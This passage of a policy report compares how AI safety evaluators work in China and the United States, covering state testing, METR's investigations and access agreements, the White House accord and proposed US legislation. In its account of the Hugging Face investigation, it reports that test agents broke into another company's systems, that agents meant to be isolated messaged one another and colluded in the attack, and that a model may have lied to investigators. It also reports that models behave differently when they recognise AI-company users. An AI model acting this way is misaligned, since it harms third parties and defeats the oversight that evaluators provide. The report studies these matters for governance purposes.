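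4. It sends a safety assessment to the CAC's provincial office, along with its list of banned keywords and its test questions.
5. Officials question the model themselves and may send the developer away to fix it. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that this could take months, and that one company had to guess why it had failed.
6. The provincial office forwards the application to the CAC in Beijing, which adds approved services to a public list.

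Outside testers can take part in the first three steps because TC260 lets a developer hire a third party to do the assessment. The developer chooses and pays the testers, as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors before the experiment there, and the testers apply the state's list of risks instead of their own. Later, the CAC can draw on technical bodies such as CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team.

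Regulators may also inspect training data and algorithms. But technology analyst Poe Zhao points out in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, in The Indian Express, that the rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a developer. A dangerous model could therefore do harm during training before any outsider has seen it.

### Political content and technical safety

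The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for political stability as well as for software that works properly. The 31 risks in the release test include both. Eight concern "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion and harming the nation's image. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and the rest cover commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised fields such as medicine.

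Some of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer can't pass just by making its model avoid politics. The model has to discuss these subjects in an approved way.

None of the 31 risks specifically covers a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. TC260's 2024 requirements mention these dangers only as something developers should watch. The pass marks would also be too lenient for them, since a model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass step 2. That may be tolerable if the answers are rude, but not if one of them gives workable instructions for making a pathogen.

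CAICT runs a separate, voluntary programme that covers technical risks in more depth. It invites companies to register, tests their models and issues certificates. In July 2025 it published results on how safely 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu handle computer code, rating two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable" (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). State testers also look for politically sensitive output. When CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1, they found that 6% of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories and called this a new type of "content security risk".

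Testing the two together may have helped technical safety somewhat, because developers that must satisfy censors already employ people to probe their models. But outsiders can't always tell what a bad rating means, since a model might get one for writing malicious code or for mentioning a banned subject. Singer and colleagues add that the quality and nature of the members' evaluations are sometimes unclear. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) raises the more basic objection that parts of what the Chinese state means by AI safety would count as unsafe in a freer society.

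### Legal limits on outside scrutiny

A group that wants to register as a non-profit generally still needs a government agency to supervise it, and the grassroots organisations Spires studied often couldn't meet this requirement. Foreign non-profits have faced a similar rule since 2017 and must also register with the police. Ministry institutes and university centres already have a supervisor. An independent group can register as a company instead, but that gives it no right to examine anyone's models.

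Secrecy law restricts what testers can say about the state. The revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, also protects "work secrets", which are official information that isn't a state secret but could do harm if leaked. Officials decide what falls into either category. Someone who found a flaw in an AI system used by the police might not know until afterwards whether publishing it was a crime. Chinese audit firms cited similar secrecy concerns for years to keep their working papers from American inspectors.

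The third limit is on disclosing software flaws. Under rules that took effect in September 2021, a company that learns of a vulnerability in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Independent researchers don't have to tell the ministry, but if they want to publish a flaw before the company has fixed it, they must first consult the company and report to the industry and public security ministries. They also may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

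The ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had found the flaw in late 2021 and reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j.

It is uncertain how far these rules apply to AI models. They clearly cover the software that runs a model, but jailbreaks are harder to classify. A cautious Chinese tester would probably treat a serious jailbreak as covered, which would make joint testing with a foreign institute difficult.

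### What they criticise

Chinese bodies publish a lot about the failings of Chinese developers. Researchers at Peking University showed that a short question about paths in a tree could make DeepSeek's R1 reason endlessly. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, a state-affiliated think tank found that most coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

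CAICT gives developers some protection by reporting most of its results without naming the model, so customers often can't tell which product to avoid. It also relies on companies to volunteer, which gives it a reason not to embarrass them.

Experts are equally free to warn about the technology itself. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who helped to build CnAISDA, told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that advanced AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing about it. State agencies also issue warnings. In March 2026, CNCERT and then the Ministry of State Security described the dangers of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, and the ministry's guide became a hit on social media.

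Mild criticism of official arrangements is also possible. Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter in 2025 that critical questions remained about CnAISDA's domestic mandate, its ties to the government and its ability to test models. But the newsletter was in English and mostly for foreigners, and no senior official had much reason to defend CnAISDA.

Censorship and the state's own uses of AI, such as surveillance, are a different matter. The American institute tested whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points, but no Chinese safety body seems to have published a comparable study that treats such answers as a fault. Chinese developers would fail the release test if their models did not give such answers.

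The experience of Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, suggests roughly where the limit lies and that it can move. In 2019 she published a widely read essay against a plan to use facial recognition in the Beijing subway. In July 2024 she criticised a government proposal for a national internet identity system, comparing it to putting a monitor on everyone's online activity. The post disappeared from Weibo, a large social media platform, which then barred her from posting. She doesn't work for an AI safety body and the second proposal wasn't mainly about AI, so the case is only indirect evidence. But Tsinghua is CnAISDA's most prominent member, and researchers there presumably noticed what happened to her.

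### Why no open clash has appeared

There is no public record of an open conflict between any of these bodies and the Chinese state. The government is not known to have dismissed a director over a finding, closed an institute or ordered one to withdraw a report about AI risk.

This absence suggests that the authorities do not regard every technical criticism of a national champion as disloyal. DeepSeek became a national success in early 2025 and its founder met Xi Jinping, yet CAICT and Peking University still published reports of flaws in its best-known model.

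It reveals much less about how the state would react to criticism of itself. As in other countries, staff may never propose a project that their ministry would dislike. The press might not be allowed to report a dispute, so the lack of a reported scandal is weaker evidence in China than in Britain. CnAISDA is also less than two years old and, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, does not test models itself, so it has had few chances to find anything unwelcome.

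The argument over slowing AI development might be a better test. In September 2026, after American executives called for a slower pace, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). That same month, TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists some of the dangers that worry those executives, including models that improve themselves or deceive their evaluators. A Chinese institute could cite the framework to argue for a slowdown, but that would publicly contradict the ministry.

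### Influence at home or a voice abroad

Some observers think these bodies have real technical influence. AI Safety in China reports that the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs a TC260 group on AI safety, with vice-chairs from CNCERT, CAICT and a police ministry institute. This allows people who test models to write the standards. The Party's leadership has also adopted some of the bodies' concerns. The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI warned of "unprecedented risks" and called for systems of technical monitoring and emergency response. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance.

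It is hard to tell how much of this the experts caused. Chinese leaders also read foreign news about AI accidents and may have picked advisers who already agreed with them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* finds that much of the academic debate has had limited influence on policy. Zhao notes that the framework is guidance, so a developer can ignore it without breaking the law. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gives a more hopeful assessment, but MIRI campaigns for an international agreement to restrain AI, so it has a reason to look for willing partners.

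Others see the bodies mainly as representatives of the state abroad, and CnAISDA fits this description well. Its website appeared only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. China had not been a founding member of the international network of institutes, and CnAISDA gave it a body to represent it at meetings of such institutes. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who announced CnAISDA, used the occasion to defend open-source models, which China's developers specialise in, against a warning from the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

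Scientific societies can play a similar part. In April 2026, 16 of them issued a joint initiative opposing "technological hegemony" and "exclusive 'small circles'", phrases that Chinese diplomats also use about the United States (Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*).

CnAISDA's diplomatic role may shrink now that the Chinese government has a formal channel of its own. China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 member countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Even before then, American officials had not engaged seriously with China's safety researchers, as Asia Society notes, and the United States restricts exports to one CnAISDA member, the Beijing Academy.

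The two accounts mostly describe different bodies, so they conflict less than they seem to. CnAISDA represents China abroad and has little technical capacity, while CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory test models and help write standards at home. Their influence still does not extend to the CAC's release test, which determines what reaches the public. Adding questions about weapons or loss of control to that test, with a pass mark strict enough to matter, would be much stronger evidence of influence than another framework.

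## Private evaluators between developers and governments

Private evaluators in the United States can criticise developers and the government more freely than the Chinese bodies can, but they depend on developers for access. In autumn 2026, American developers promised them much more access, the White House encouraged this, and the two sides argued about who would control the results.

### How the early arrangements worked

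METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The team said then that to judge the risks reliably, it would need the final version of the model and the chance to train it further. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, describes METR's early tests for OpenAI, Anthropic and others as informal pilots. The companies gave METR some non-public access and free computing credits, but METR thought outside evaluators should have formal arrangements and guaranteed access.

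OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what the published version left out: parts of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. He said the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report that wasn't meant as formal oversight. The second argument gets weaker as companies and politicians begin to treat METR's reports as oversight.

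Readers may also lack evidence because a developer left it out of a report rather than redacting it. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, but only summarized them. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers tried to mark each conclusion that depends on evidence the public can't see, but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

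Access had already deepened by then. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe both what they found and the terms they worked under. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are METR employees, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, joined them as a contractor. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits:

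1. From 29 to 31 July, they studied part of a set of about 285 transcripts, which record what each agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion.
2. On 5 and 6 August, they returned to ask how OpenAI had put the data together and to run more experiments.
3. On 15 and 16 August, they worked with a larger set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set and brought the total to about 1,300. OpenAI supplied it after the investigators' second private report said that the data was incomplete.

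The investigators also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. METR followed its usual policy of taking no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The investigators could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated.

They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI let METR publish these findings, though they were probably unwelcome to the company.

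OpenAI had more control over which questions the investigators could answer. It set the dates they could cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. METR has called for independent investigations into such root causes, which it says could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

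OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report had more than 100. METR's main protection was a statement at the top of the published report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The right to make such a statement lets an evaluator tell readers that a fact was suppressed, even though it can't publish the fact itself.

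METR was unusually open about a subtler pressure. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI had not threatened them, but the pressure existed anyway because METR depends on developers' goodwill for its next investigation.

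To read every transcript in six days, the three investigators would each have had to read about 72 a day, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. So they gave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model lied to them. Future investigators could check for this by repeating some of the analysis with another company's model.

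A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. The comparison is fair, since the board has legal powers and can investigate without an airline's invitation.

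### The pledges and the contracts

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. To make a slowdown verifiable, he proposed embedding outside evaluators in the companies. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that Amodei offered them the same kind of access that Anthropic's own risk teams have, and the right to publish. Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but it couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would also give outside evaluators more access.

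Six days later, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The deal isn't exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, so Accenture can do similar work for other developers.

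Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, though it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make such evaluators "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists the letter's minimum conditions, which are that AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that its pay must not depend on what it finds. Accenture may struggle to meet the condition on other business, because it makes money by helping companies and governments adopt AI.

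The contract with METR took longer. In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect trade secrets. METR responded publicly on 14 October by proposing that developers allow evaluators to interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work inside the company.

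*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, describes the main terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

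These are much better terms than METR had at OpenAI in the summer:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | METR, with free use of OpenAI's models | Six days on site, with data that OpenAI supplied | OpenAI could redact nearly anything non-public |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | METR, under its usual policy | Standing access close to an employee's | No veto; METR can dispute narrow redactions |
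| Accenture at Anthropic, announced September 2026 | Anthropic | Standing access planned, but more limited than METR's at first | Fewer rights than METR |

Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one at the highest level. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Those at the lowest level see less, study a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

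Anthropic decides what level of access and publication rights each evaluator gets, which gives it a less visible means of control than a veto. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio more of both after the current review. An evaluator hoping for a higher level might hesitate to write a harsh report, even if Anthropic never rewards a lenient one.

The reports of the METR agreement also don't mention a notice period or any protection against early termination. METR's team works on Anthropic's computers in Anthropic's offices, so the company could presumably shut the team out within a day. Anthropic has advertised the arrangement widely, so the damage to its reputation would discourage this. Anthropic compared the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, but a bank can't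 remove its examiners.

### A finding that Anthropic allowed

On 5 November METR published a report concluding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The work was separate from the October agreement and had started months before it. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown and which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

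The estimate is uncertain, ranging from roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic also redacted a lot of the evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's warning that the public version omitted some of the findings that most shaped METR's conclusions about risk. The missing parts included an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

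Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speedup would help competitors speed up too, and so increase the danger that worried METR. That is plausible, but a company could use the same argument to hide almost any explanation of its progress. A second evaluator with access to the unredacted report could check METR's reasoning without publishing the details. The researchers who signed the September letter similarly wanted developers to admit several evaluators on equal terms.

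### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak and Balesni both linked their dismissal to their contacts with evaluators. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says that talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies ever sharing the company's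 intellectual property (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three safety researchers it had fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement that an internal investigation found a breach of trust going beyond what the researchers described in an open letter. OpenAI also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns and that it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers.

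Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not described the alleged breach. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* cites the Wall Street Journal's sources, who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to brief evaluators has to share sensitive information with them, and may overstep a limit that the company never made clear. A company needs some limits, or evaluators would become an easy route for leaks.

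The dismissals may harm evaluation even if they were justified. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because an auditor with a million documents can achieve as little as an auditor with none. If he is right, a developer could comply fully with an access agreement and still make it nearly useless by frightening its staff.

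The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use the affair as an excuse to withdraw from METR. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce the details in the coming weeks. It did not name the assessors or give any terms, so it was unclear whether OpenAI would grant them the same publication rights that METR obtained from Anthropic six days later.

### The White House accord

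Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September: Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will have internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside assessor, and a board committee to oversee the work.

The third commitment is to partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Because the company decides how its controls are meant to work, an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as designed. A stricter commitment would have required the auditor to assess whether the controls were good enough.

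Each company also chooses its own auditor. The accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The accord doesn't define "independent" either. Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI audits, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications or conflicts of interest. Stricter qualifications would probably bring her firm more business, but her reading of the text is accurate. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

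The auditor reports to the board committee. The four commitments don't include publishing the report or sending it to the government, though a company may do either. The committee must be independent, but its members are directors of the company, and publishing a damaging report could hurt the shareholders they represent.

If an auditor finds a problem, the committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it, but the accord gives nobody outside the company a way to enforce this. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Its text says that turning the steps into law later "may make sense".

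Some critics doubt that a law would improve audits much. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's legislature, argued that voluntary tests can also be a performance to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements help to prevent this. The two arguments are compatible, since under a law with weak requirements companies would be certified for doing very little.

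### Why a government that opposes regulation likes private auditors

The Trump administration blocked most reports from its own institute in June 2026, and three months later it encouraged companies to hire outside auditors. In both cases, the government avoided publishing unwelcome findings about American models in its own name.

Private audits let a government respond to public worry about AI without passing a law or hiring officials. The companies or the evaluators' donors pay for the audits, and a company that fails one takes most of the blame. Trump could praise developers for "tremendous self-policing", as ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reports, and leave them free to keep building. If the arrangement failed, he could still turn to regulation and say the industry had wasted its chance.

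The government doesn't need these audits for its own information, because it already has the NSA's classified tests. It can therefore keep its own advice private and leave reassuring the public to groups that people may trust more than the White House. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a government tolerated free publication only when embarrassing findings were rare or did little damage. The accord keeps the expected embarrassment low, because auditors report to boards and study companies rather than policy.

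Developers have their own reasons to like the idea of private evaluators. A paper that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology co-wrote in September warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies because small rivals can't afford to comply (Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026)). It also notes that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks and may miss harm to civil rights. Bogen argues that outside testers can't change how companies behave unless someone can make the companies act on the results.

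### Money, staff and conflicts of interest

METR announced in August that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, according to CNBC (2026). It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. But even spread over three years, the $71 million would come to about $24 million a year, more than twice what Congress gives the American institute.

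Staff are harder to find than money. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. Placing six people in each of the six companies that signed the accord would take 36 of them, leaving few for other work. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, a standard no evaluator comes close to meeting. Kevin Werbach, who studies AI accountability at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now".

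The private evaluation sector is growing. Vals AI, a company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in new funding. Large accounting and consulting firms could supply staff faster than non-profits can, but they have more commercial ties to the companies they would examine.

The most common worry about conflicts of interest is that evaluators want developers to invite them back. Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her they "have to be careful" for this reason. METR's own comments on the Hugging Face report show that refusing payment doesn't remove the problem, because access matters to an evaluator as much as fees do. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, made a similar point to CNBC about auditors who fear that an unfavourable report will lose them business. The credit rating agencies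 that rated mortgage securities before 2008 had the same incentive.

Embedding evaluators in a company could also put social pressure on them. Chiodo worries that auditors who have a desk there and go to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating staff would help, although each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems.

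David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, is among those who have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This addresses direct payments but not fully personal ties, which are common in a field where a few hundred people know one another. METR's November report is better evidence in its favour, since a group that wanted to protect Anthropic would have been unlikely to announce that the company was accelerating.

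Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest may get misleading results. In August the non-profit Transluce reported that advanced models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to work for AI companies. An evaluator working inside a developer might therefore see better behaviour than the public does. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer show this.

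### What hold the state has

Donors fund METR, so no president can dismiss its chief executive or cut its budget. But the American government has other ways to pressure a private evaluator.

Control over secrets is probably the most useful of these. If the NSA chose not to share its classified assessments with an evaluator, the evaluator might repeat work the government has already done, or miss a danger that officials know about. An evaluator that accepts security clearances gets better information, but officials can revoke those clearances, and people who hold them often have to submit related writing for official review before publishing it.

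The US government has already used security clearances against a critic and his employer in the neighbouring field of cybersecurity. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Trump also suspended the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs worked. Krebs resigned from the company a week later.

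Export rules give the government a faster way to limit evaluators' access to models. The June order on Anthropic's models would presumably have stopped an evaluator's foreign staff from testing them. Apollo Research, which started in London, is probably more exposed to such an order than METR. Officials could also ask developers to withhold a model from a particular evaluator, as the White House reportedly did with the British institute.

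A non-profit could also lose its tax exemption, which would end its donors' tax deductions and make it harder for charitable foundations to give. Federal law offers some protection by forbidding the president to ask the Internal Revenue Service to audit a particular taxpayer. Trump still announced in 2025 that he would take away Harvard University's exemption.

The government is not known to have used any of these tools to punish an AI evaluator. Sacks's criticism of METR is the closest to a public attack, and he made it after leaving his White House post, though he still sits on the president's council of science advisers. So far, evaluators' findings have mostly embarrassed companies and given officials little reason to retaliate. Officials might react differently if METR reported that a model the Pentagon uses was unsafe, or that the accord the president signed wasn't working.

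## Proposed designs and the evidence for each

A private evaluator sees only what a developer agrees to show it, and the American institute publishes only what the administration allows. Bills before Congress in late 2026 would give some testers firmer rights, but most would also give a federal official direct power over the testers.

| Design | Who chooses the monitor | Who pays | Who can remove it |
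|---|---|---|---|
| Institute fixed in law (H.R. 9363) | Commerce Secretary appoints the director | Congress | Commerce Secretary |
| Licensed verifiers (H.R. 9925) | Commerce Department licenses them; each developer hires one | Developer | Commerce Department, by revoking the licence; developer, by hiring another |
| Compulsory review by the NSA (American AI Security Act) | President nominates the NSA's head | Congress | President |
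| State-approved verifiers (California's SB 813, as introduced) | State attorney general approves them; developers hire them | Developer | State attorney general or developer |
| Random assignment with pooled payment | A lottery | A common fund | Whoever controls the list of eligible auditors |

### A government institute fixed in law

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026), in its 16 June version, would establish the American institute in statute for the first time. The institute would stay inside NIST and become the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A president could no longer abolish it by announcement. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal, so the bill would not have prevented the removal of Collin Burns in April.

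H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year. An earlier draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The House science committee put off any change to the funding when it approved the bill, Roll Call (2026) reports. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the Vice President earns, which might help the institute compete with developers for staff.

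The whole section would expire after five years. Congress would have to renew the institute, and the president could veto the renewal, so the institute would have some reason to avoid displeasing either.

The bill does more to give the institute influence. It would include the director in any White House interagency process on AI policy and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In June 2026 officials seem to have decided to restrict Anthropic's models with little input from the institute. The first provision would have given its director a place in such discussions.

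The director "may" release an evaluation but would not have to, and no rule would stop the Commerce Secretary from replacing a director who released one against the White House's wishes. Developers would get firmer protection than the director. The institute would need a developer's consent to publish information the developer had supplied, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. These limits make companies more willing to share information, but they could also be very broad, because a developer might argue that test results from a model it lent to the institute count as information it supplied.

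The Commerce Secretary could also study whether to move the institute out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into a separate agency within the department. A separate agency would have a more visible budget and more direct access to the Secretary, but it would lose the technical managers at NIST who now sit between the institute and political appointees. The Secretary would control the institute in either place, so the move would affect its influence more than its independence.

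Hanretty and Koop found a modest link between strong statutory protections, such as fixed terms and limits on dismissal, and independence in practice. H.R. 9363 lacks such protections. The bill would probably help the institute survive, but there's little reason to expect it to make the institute more outspoken.

### Licensed private verifiers

Obernolte and Trahan introduced H.R. 9925 in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size, and larger developers also have all the duties of smaller ones.

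| Category | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check compliance with it |
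| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The requirements apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research but sold nothing would need neither an auditor nor a verifier. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which may become a problem as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power.

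A licensed verifier would judge whether the developer has reduced the risk of catastrophe enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This is a stricter test than the one in the White House accord, under which auditors check only that controls work as the company intended. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. A model must also have contributed to the incident in certain ways, such as by helping to build a weapon or by escaping control.

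Weighing benefits against risks in this way leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Suppose a model would bring $1 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $100 million and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $10 billion and it fails. No test can currently measure such a probability with much confidence, so an official who wanted the model released could accept every experiment in a verifier's report and still reject its conclusion.

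The Commerce Secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license the verifiers. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, including rules on conflicts of interest and disclosing verifiers' funding sources. Very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. The bill sets no deadline for that first licence, so an administration that disliked outside verification could postpone the requirement by licensing nobody.

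Once a verifier is in place, its findings would take the following route:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The report must describe any limits on what the verifier could see.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it will do about the recommendations.
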